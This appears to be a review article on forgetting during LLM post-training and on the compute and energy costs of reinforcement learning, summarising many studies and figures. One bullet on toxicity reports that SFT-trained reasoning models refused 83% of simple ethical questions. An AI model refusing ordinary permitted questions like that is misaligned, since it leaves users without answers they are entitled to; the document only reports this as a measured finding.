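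The base model's circuit had 297 heads. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of them in its own circuit, and the SFT model kept about 52%. The SFT model learned the new task faster, but the reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore conclude that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting.

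This is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues than it seems, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks and not on the new one. They also compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They identified the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so a preserved circuit does not directly show that the model kept its common sense or programming skill.

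### Fresh samples matter more than the penalty

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on fresh samples from the current model, including wrong answers, weights them by their advantages, and can add a KL penalty. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams both tested each of these differences separately to find out which limits forgetting.

Training on wrong answers doesn't seem to be necessary to limit forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that trains only on the current model's correct answers, much like RAFT but with new samples for every update. It caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that trained on both right and wrong answers from other models caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT.

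The KL penalty made little difference either. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with none, and the balance between gains on the target task and losses on other tasks was similar, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They also tested REINFORCE, which doesn't compute advantages. Models trained with it usually forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO but often learned much less. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained only 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO. They conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting.

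The data has to be reasonably fresh. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the same models had written before training began. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, even though this is the kind of data that gives the smallest divergence in the example with answers A and B. One likely reason is that a model trained twice on a few fixed answers per prompt learns to repeat those particular texts instead of keeping the whole range of answers it could have given.

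Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. In tests on two Qwen models, this version of SFT matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with mild forgetting or none. It also takes less compute than full reinforcement learning. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

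### Why imitation might do more damage

Reinforcement learning's advantage is surprising because SFT might seem likely to forget less. SFT minimises the direction of KL divergence that heavily penalises dropping a behaviour, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the direction that penalises this less.

Chen and colleagues explored this with a simple simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT did indeed forget less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge to learn 90% of the new task, against 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model had two peaks, SFT moved probability from the old peak to cover the new task and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning moved the other peak towards the new task and left the old one almost unchanged.

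They argue that real language models resemble the version with two peaks, since they already have many kinds of behaviour. But as they moved the new task further from anything the model already did, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for two well-separated peaks, though its assumptions favour retention because its reinforcement-learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour.

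Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*: SFT copies a teacher's phrasing as well as its answers. They analyse a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways and outputs the highest-scoring phrase. Suppose the right answer to an old question is "no", with a score of 2.0 against 1.5 for "yes". The new teacher always writes "yes" the same way but varies the wording of "no". Imitation might then add 0.8 to the favoured "yes" and only 0.1 to the best "no". "Yes" would now score 2.3 against 2.1 for "no", so the model would answer wrongly even though the teacher never made a mistake.

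A reward for correctness is the same for every phrasing of an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that if the model starts with no preference among phrasings, exact policy-gradient updates will not create one. Real language models start with many of these preferences, so the proof shows how correct examples can cause forgetting but not how much they cause in practice.

### The choice of learning rate

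Much of SFT's forgetting may come from updates that are too large. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less than people think, and questions whether on-policy methods have a practical advantage once developers tune SFT for retention. It notes that some earlier studies used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for SFT on language tasks, but none below 0.00001, so a lower rate might have given a better trade-off between new-task performance and retention.

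In SFT on a model's own earlier answers, Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001. This reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that a lower learning rate had a much larger benefit in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Whether the student trained on its own text made little difference, though at equal learning rates, training on other text usually caused slightly less forgetting.

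This result doesn't necessarily contradict the on-policy explanation. In distillation, the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities regardless of where the text came from, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own samples determine which solution it moves towards. On-policy data may therefore help mainly when it changes what the model is trained towards.

How much a model forgets in supervised fine-tuning also depends on how similar it is to its teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models were fine-tuned to imitate answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B lost a much broader range of abilities than Qwen3-14B, whose own answers were more like the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions outside the training task, the Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

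### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Most of these experiments teach a model one new task, but forgetting can build up when a model learns many tasks in a row. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. In most tests, each task introduced new categories with five labelled pictures each, and the model could not revisit earlier pictures. The table shows the average fall, in percentage points, from a model's best accuracy on each earlier task to its final accuracy. RaPO is the team's method.

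| Pictures | Number of tasks | SFT | GRPO | RaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (200 categories in varied styles) | 10 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-A (200 categories, difficult photographs) | 20 | 79.7 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 20 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 25.4 |
| DomainNet (same categories, new styles) | 6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT every time, but a loss of 48 points would make a model useless for many purposes. Part of the loss may come from the test getting harder, because the model chooses from all the category names it has seen so far, and that list grows with each task. On DomainNet, where the list stayed the same, both methods forgot very little.

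Lou and colleagues found that answers given the same reward in GRPO can differ greatly in how far they have drifted from the previous task's model. To test whether this drift affects forgetting, they changed the reward in groups where every answer was correct. Rewarding only the answers with less drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with more drift increased it.

RaPO turns this finding into a bonus of 0.5 × exp(−20 × drift), where drift is the average per-token log-ratio between the probabilities of the current model and those of the model from the previous task. Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.05 get bonuses of 0.41 and 0.18, so training favours the first. The bonus also lets the model learn from groups of all-correct answers, which GRPO normally ignores. An ordinary KL penalty reduced forgetting much less. Removing it from GRPO raised forgetting on ImageNet-R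 only from 20.0 to 22.9 points.

Larger and newer models can forget too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts, one after another. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when each task was tested immediately after training on it to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. GRPO still lost nearly 11 points, about half as much as SFT.

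Abilities the model had before the sequence also declined. On 11 general benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after SFT. Individual scores after GRPO showed large changes in both directions. The score on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, while the score on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

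Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts. They prove that

loss on an old task ≤ B √( H × D / 2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old task. With B = 1 and H = 100, a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. Measuring the divergence on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar.

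On-policy training may also depend on other parts of the set-up, such as LoRA, to limit forgetting. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large pre-trained robot-control models on sequences of tasks using GRPO and LoRA, and the average loss on earlier tasks stayed below two points. On one set of tasks, replacing GRPO with SFT raised the loss from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Keeping GRPO but training all the weights instead of using LoRA raised it to 40.9. In that run, average success across all tasks fell from about 57% before training to 7% afterwards, so the model had lost both new and old skills.

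## Counting forgotten answers one question at a time

Most of the comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning relied on average benchmark scores, which can rise even when a model starts missing many questions it used to get right. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training and 72 after may have kept all 70 and gained 2, or lost 8 and gained 10.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count losses and gains separately because facts are not interchangeable. Remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong (8% in the example), and "backward transfer" as the share whose answers go from wrong to right (10%).

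*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also divides the losses by the number of answers that were right before training. Here that gives 8 out of 70, or 11.4%. This second figure is fairer when comparing a strong model with a weak one, because a weak model has fewer right answers to lose.

### Lucky guesses and chance

On a multiple-choice test, a lost answer may only have been a lucky guess. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, a guess is wrong three times out of four, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. The model in the example therefore knew about 60 answers, not 70. If a is the accuracy, the expected loss from luck alone is

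chance forgetting = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

This comes to 0.10 × 0.28, or 2.8%. Subtracting it leaves 5.2% forgotten. The same correction reduces the gains from 10% to 7.2%.

The correction is probably too small, because it treats questions the model guessed before training as no harder than the others afterwards. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses the other 40 and doesn't change during training. It gets about 10 right by luck on the first run and misses 7.5 of those on the second. The formula subtracts only 3, so the unchanged model seems to have forgotten 4.5% of the questions. The error should be smaller for real models, which often repeat the same wrong answer.

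Answers also change between runs for other reasons. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4% of results flipped between right and wrong when the same models answered the same questions twice. The rate ranged from zero for one model to 10.9% for another. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this noise usually affects comparisons between models more than the choice of questions does, and that averaging several answers per question reduces it.

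Harmon and colleagues report that their totals varied little across repeated runs, but an unchanged model could also produce a similar number of flips every time. A better control would be to test the original model twice and count its flips.

### Rates at each stage of training

The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues tested each model before and after training on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, which they split into nearly 100 smaller tests. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. The table gives the corrected losses and gains as percentages of all questions. The label "RL" marks the reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

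| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pre-training on maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B (RL) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B to 32B | 6.0–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
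| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (RL) | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | LIMO, 32B, two versions | 2.6–3.0 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | INTELLECT-2, 32B (RL) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
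| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker-7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron code models, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

In the later conference version of the paper, Harmon and colleagues call losses of 10% to 20% moderate and anything below that low. Most of the losses are low by this standard, but not trivial. QwQ-32B lost about one in 13 of the answers its base model knew, and OpenMath2 lost more than half. Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 among models trained from an instruction-tuned model, but its starting scores are identical to those of the base Llama 3.1 8B, so it may belong in the other group.

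The three RL reasoning models lost 1.3%, 5.4% and 21.4%, a range too wide to give a typical rate for reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 also gained almost nothing, so its low figure probably means training barely changed the model. Harmon and colleagues do not separate reinforcement learning from SFT, because they saw similar patterns in both. That similarity is weak evidence against the controlled comparisons, since the released models also differ in size, data and starting point.

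Larger models usually lost less. In the s1.1 family, the loss fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion.

The tables also include real cases in which gains offset losses. After more pre-training on code, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost the answers to 9.5% of all logic questions and gained the answers to 9.7%. The share it knew, corrected for guessing, went from 52.5% to 51.9%, so an average would have shown almost no change.

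### Lost knowledge and lost formats

The largest losses were usually in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. QwQ-32B lost 15.7% of the culture questions and 13.2% of the knowledge questions, but only 1.5% in maths, where it gained 22.5%. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% in culture and 20.6% in knowledge.

These category names are broader than the tests they cover. Culture consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. Knowledge includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, law, politics and similar subjects form a separate category, in which QwQ-32B lost only 3.1% and gained 6.3%. The results therefore don't show that training erased cultural knowledge in general.

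Some of the lost answers were also formatting failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often did not follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The code-reasoning models put answers inside Python code, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to express it.

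Multiple-choice tests can miss losses too, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised training on a specialised subject lowered a model's score on TriviaQA, which requires it to produce the answer itself, from 65.0 to 44.0. Its multiple-choice scores on MMLU and a medical test stayed the same or rose slightly. Reinforcement learning can improve recall when facts are the training task. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model's rare correct answers made it recall those facts more reliably.

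### Merging two models

Harmon and colleagues conclude from tests on three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. Model averaging had looked like a good remedy for the alignment tax.

Blending was modestly successful for only one pair of models. A blend of 80% Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20% OpenThinker-7B scored 67.3% on MMLU, compared with 66.1% for the original and 60.0% for the tuned model. Compared with the original, it lost the answers to 3.6% of all questions. But blends of the same original with the newer OpenThinker3-7B lost the answers to 26% to 34% of all questions and gained only about 2%. They often repeated words without reaching an answer. Compared with the tuned model, blends involving Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost the answers to 9.5% to 15.3% of all questions and gained about as many or fewer.

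Lin and colleagues, who favoured averaging, merged models from before and after reward training. The OpenThinker models come from large supervised runs on reasoning examples, which probably moved the weights much further. Harmon and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that other successful merges combined eight or more models. But Lin's team also merged two, so the number of models can't explain the disagreement with them.

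The standards also differed between the two studies. Lin and colleagues tuned the blend for the best trade-off between reward and average benchmark scores. A blend can do well by that standard and still lose many individual answers. Harmon and colleagues counted every lost answer but tried only a few fixed proportions, so a different proportion might have worked better. Distance between the weights may not be the whole explanation either, since Hu and colleagues improved some models by blending across all of post-training.

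### Problems lost during reinforcement learning

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted forgotten answers while using GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of test problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept growing.

A plausible cause of this forgetting is how GRPO computes updates. A problem that the model always solves adds nothing to the update, but updates from other problems still change the shared weights. Any damage to the model's performance on the solved problem goes uncorrected until the model starts getting it wrong.

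When Qin and colleagues rechecked problems on which every sampled answer had been right, they found a mix of right and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%). This may overstate the forgetting, because a model with a constant 97% success rate on a problem would still make at least one error in eight attempts about 22% of the time. Lucky successes also increase the number of once-solved problems that the model can later "forget".

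A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Qin and colleagues started from the same saved model and reviewed the same solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Compared with immediate review, retention was lower the longer the delay, a pattern that chance errors alone would not explain.

At every fifth step, their remedy, ReMind, replaces a tenth of the batch with previously solved problems. The model generates new answers to them, so the number of rollouts stays the same. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 57.9% before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after GRPO with ReMind.

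### Audits of released reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released reasoning models. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and instruction following, all nine SFT models in their main comparison got worse on average, but only one of the six RL models did. But all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more of these abilities to lose.

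Huan and colleagues therefore also trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems with reinforcement learning and, separately, with SFT. Its instruction-following score rose from 69.2% to 70.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to about 42% with SFT, so the starting point can't explain the whole difference. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) avoided using released models for this kind of comparison because their training data differ.

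Whether a model's losses outweigh its gains can depend on the choice of test. Harmon and colleagues found that s1.1-7B lost 7.7% and gained 9.1%, a small net improvement. Huan and colleagues found that the same model's relative loss on tests of conversation and instruction following was 1.7 times its relative gain in maths.

Several 2026 studies looked at abilities that accuracy tests can miss:

- **Instruction following.** *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible losses when DeepSeek-R1-Distill models received further reinforcement learning.
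- **Calibration.** In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO on maths problems raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362, as the model became more confident even in wrong answers.
- **Perception.** Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, report that open-source reasoning models got worse at basic abilities such as perception.
- **Toxicity and refusals.** Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. An average toxicity score under neutral instructions was 17.7 for the instruction-tuned models, 31.4 after reinforcement learning and 41.9 after SFT. The SFT models' accuracy on simple ethical questions fell from 59% to 26%, but they refused 83% of those questions, so much of that loss was refusal.

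A model can also maintain its scores on common tests while getting worse on a less common one. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, using methods other than on-policy reinforcement learning. Its scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval rose by less than 1%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

### What released models can reveal about frequency

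By these counts, some widely used models lost many answers, and the losses vary greatly from model to model. The counts can't be used to estimate how likely a new training run is to cause forgetting, because the models aren't a random sample of all training runs. Developers tend to release the version that scored best and abandon runs that collapsed, so serious damage is probably more common across all training runs than among released models.

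Research on forgetting may have the opposite bias, because studying or preventing forgetting requires a set-up in which it occurs. Harmon and colleagues rated the forgetting in seven of ten earlier studies as high, but found far less in most of the released models they tested. Harmon's and Huan's audits are not independent evidence, because both samples include OpenThinker, s1.1, LIMO and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

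The developers' own reports fill few of the gaps. Kini and colleagues checked eight models or model families. The reports covered safety for five and stereotyping for three, but none covered toxicity, privacy, ethical judgement or robustness to unfamiliar questions. To estimate how often training causes forgetting, researchers would need all of a developer's training runs, including the abandoned ones, with the same questions asked several times before and after each run.

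## The GPU-hours that reinforcement learning takes in language models

Abandoned training runs make both compute use and forgetting harder to study. A developer can use far more compute on experiments and failed runs than on the run that produces the released model, and many published figures omit that extra compute. Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough minimum for a single run, and the few detailed records show how far actual use exceeds it.

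### Ten operations per parameter per token

When a language model reads or writes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training on that token takes about six operations per parameter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore needs about ten operations per parameter for every token the model generates, with two to generate the token, two to run the reference model on it, and six to train on it.

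| Work | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2 |
| Running the reference model | 2 |
| Training | 6 |
| Total | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning on an existing answer needs only the six training operations.

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters goes once through 20,000 prompts and writes 16 answers to each, with 4,000 tokens per answer. That makes 1.28 billion tokens, so the run needs

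10 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Supervised training on one 4,000-token answer per prompt would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, so reinforcement learning takes about 27 times as much compute. Most of the difference comes from generating 16 answers per prompt instead of using one. The extra work per token multiplies the total by only 1.7.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured speed of supervised training for a language model in English and Indian languages. Each Nvidia H200 chip performed about 305 trillion operations per second, or 31% of its peak. At that speed, the reinforcement-learning run in the example would take roughly 82 GPU-hours and the supervised run roughly 3.

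The count leaves out the prompts, any reward model and the extra computation for attention in long texts. Without a KL penalty, the total falls from ten operations to eight. Some trainers also recompute the old model's probabilities, which adds two operations. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. Raj and colleagues' model has 31.8 billion parameters but uses about 3.3 billion per token.

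### Why real runs take longer

Generating text uses chips inefficiently because producing one token takes little arithmetic but requires reading all the active weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. An Nvidia H100 needs about 4 milliseconds to read that much, but only about 0.014 milliseconds at peak speed to do the arithmetic for one token. Generating hundreds of answers at once spreads each read across all of them, but this helps less as answers finish and only a few long ones remain.

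Those long answers also delay the update, because GRPO can't calculate a group's advantages until its last answer is complete. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384. Generation took 81% of the time per training step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In an earlier stage with school arithmetic and a much lower length limit, it took 37% and 23%.

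In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on maths problems with Qwen3-4B. Each step took 1,148 seconds to generate answers and 121 seconds to train on them. The first figure seems to include the reference model's pass. By the operation count, generation and the reference model's pass should make up 40% of the work, but they took 90% of the time.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One supervised run of the 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples took 9,015 GPU-hours for 22.1 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning version took 95,900 GPU-hours for 18.7 billion tokens, nearly 13 times as many per token, whereas the operation count predicts less than twice as many. Part of the gap may come from answers that the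 model generated but the trainer discarded.

Olmo 3's reasoning answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The chips that computed updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. They drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the chips that generated text.

### Three published records

Developing Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting the generation of synthetic training data on another type of chip. Reinforcement learning accounted for 1.4 million of these, or 17%. About 92% of the reinforcement-learning hours went to development, which includes failed runs and tests of rewards and settings. The final runs took about 115,000 GPU-hours.

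Reinforcement learning for CantoneseLLM v2 took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including three failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues report 327 GPU-hours for all the other stages, but their breakdown lists 283 GPU-hours for supervised and preference training and 302 hours on Google's TPU chips for further pre-training.

Raj and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours for their released model, Evon v3.3. The other training stages took about 52,500 GPU-hours in total. These figures exclude discarded runs and experiments.

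The shares differ mainly because the reports count different things. The table also compares reinforcement learning with post-training alone (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning).

| Record | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning | Share of all reported training | Share of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, with development | 1,412,630 | 17% | 79% |
| Olmo 3, final runs only | 115,142 | 8% | 83% |
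| CantoneseLLM v2, without failed attempts | 1,697 | 84% | 86% |
| Evon v3.3, released model only | 763 | 1.4% | 4% |

Olmo 3 and CantoneseLLM v2 differ greatly in the third column but are almost the same in the fourth. The Allen Institute pre-trained Olmo 3 from scratch, which took a huge amount of compute and so lowers reinforcement learning's share of the total. Cheng and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and their total excludes Alibaba's pre-training.

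Reinforcement learning took a small share of Evon's GPU-hours, even within post-training. Evon's developers ran only 40 reinforcement-learning steps, compared with 300 to 400 in the main stage of CantoneseLLM v2. They used about 17,200 GPU-hours for supervised training on millions of examples. Before that, they had continued pre-training an Nvidia model on more than a trillion tokens.

Training that takes few GPU-hours can still damage a model. During Evon's short run, the share of reading questions in Indian languages that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. Raj and colleagues think the model could still read these languages and had mostly lost the tendency to reply in them.

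### Energy and failed attempts

Morrison and colleagues estimate that developing Olmo 3 used 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including data generation and data-centre overhead. The final training runs used 1,947 megawatt-hours. The entries for reinforcement learning add up to about 115 megawatt-hours, or 6% of the final runs' total. Generating answers used 87% of the electricity for reinforcement learning.

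Most of this energy went into post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, which took 98 megawatt-hours. That is 17 times as much as the ordinary instruction-following version took, excluding a supervised stage that the two shared. The trainer processed 33 times as many tokens for the reasoning version. Reinforcement learning improved instruction following by 8 to 13 points and complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points over the preceding preference-training stage.

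Failed runs add to the GPU-hours that development takes, as they did for CantoneseLLM v2. The first attempt at the main stage for the larger model reached a higher validation reward than any later attempt, and a developer who watched only the reward might have released the resulting model. But its entropy had fallen by 82%, a sign that its answers were losing variety, and its gradients had become unstable. A second attempt also lost much of its entropy, and a third ran out of memory after two steps. The fourth succeeded with a lower learning rate and a looser upper clipping limit.

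Some of the successful run's GPU-hours also went to recovering performance lost in earlier training. Supervised training had lowered the larger model's average benchmark score from 74.4 to 61.9, and preference training recovered only about two points. Reinforcement learning brought the score back to 73.2. Some of the earlier loss came from answers that never ended or had the wrong format, so the recovery doesn't mean the model relearned a corresponding amount of knowledge.

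### Disclosures by larger developers

DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s to develop its reasoning model R1, according to its 2025 paper. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 itself took 41,000, and creating supervised data took 5,000. The total is about 5% of the 2.79 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for the underlying model, V3. For V3.2, released later in 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had used 1.6% as much compute as its pre-training.

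In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning and that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. When xAI released Grok 4 that July, it said its reinforcement learning was on the scale of pre-training and had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Without a figure for GPU-hours, outsiders can't check how close the two stages were in compute. These statements suggest that spending grew quickly during 2025, but they can't be used to measure the growth because one gives dollars and the other gives a number of GPUs.

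Development probably takes most of the compute at large companies too. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of what three major AI companies spend on compute for research and development. The estimate covers all kinds of training, so it doesn't give the share for reinforcement learning.

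### Returns on added compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied the effect of added compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

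Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 0.40 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 10,000 and just under 0.60 after 100,000. The last 90,000 GPU-hours add only about 0.03.

Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes have higher performance ceilings than others, so a recipe that looks better in a short test can end up worse in a long run. Many common choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling. Using a stable recipe, the researchers fitted a performance curve to the early part of training and successfully predicted the results of a run that used 100,000 GPU-hours.

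Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run's gains start to level off. They studied the earlier part of the curve with small chess models (5 million to 1 billion parameters). They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles.

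Before the scores levelled off, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same number of points. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 therefore improved scores about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, with a tenth of the extra compute. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths problems.

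For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning also rose with the budget's size, from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. These are shares of arithmetic operations. The best split in GPU-hours could be different because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training.

Reinforcement learning mostly improved single attempts. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly as reinforcement learning continued, and using the same compute for more pre-training could raise it further. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A developer who wants a model to find more solutions across many attempts may therefore gain little from a longer run.

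### Choosing which prompts to train on

GRPO can learn only from groups of answers that contain both successes and failures, and how often it gets such a group depends on how hard the prompt is. If a model succeeds on a prompt half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will be mixed. At a success rate of 90%, the figure falls to 57%, and at 99% it falls to 8%.

Before the main stage of training CantoneseLLM v2, Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 13,225 prompts, usually with eight attempts each. The model never solved 28.0% of the prompts and always solved 18.4%. They report that removing both groups reduced the compute used for generation by 46.4% without losing any training signal.

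The test generated about 97,000 answers, while the larger model's successful run generated 57,600. For that run alone, testing the prompts probably took more generation than it saved. Such a test is worthwhile in longer runs, or when developers reuse its results for several runs. The results can also go out of date, since a prompt that the model never solves at first may become useful later.

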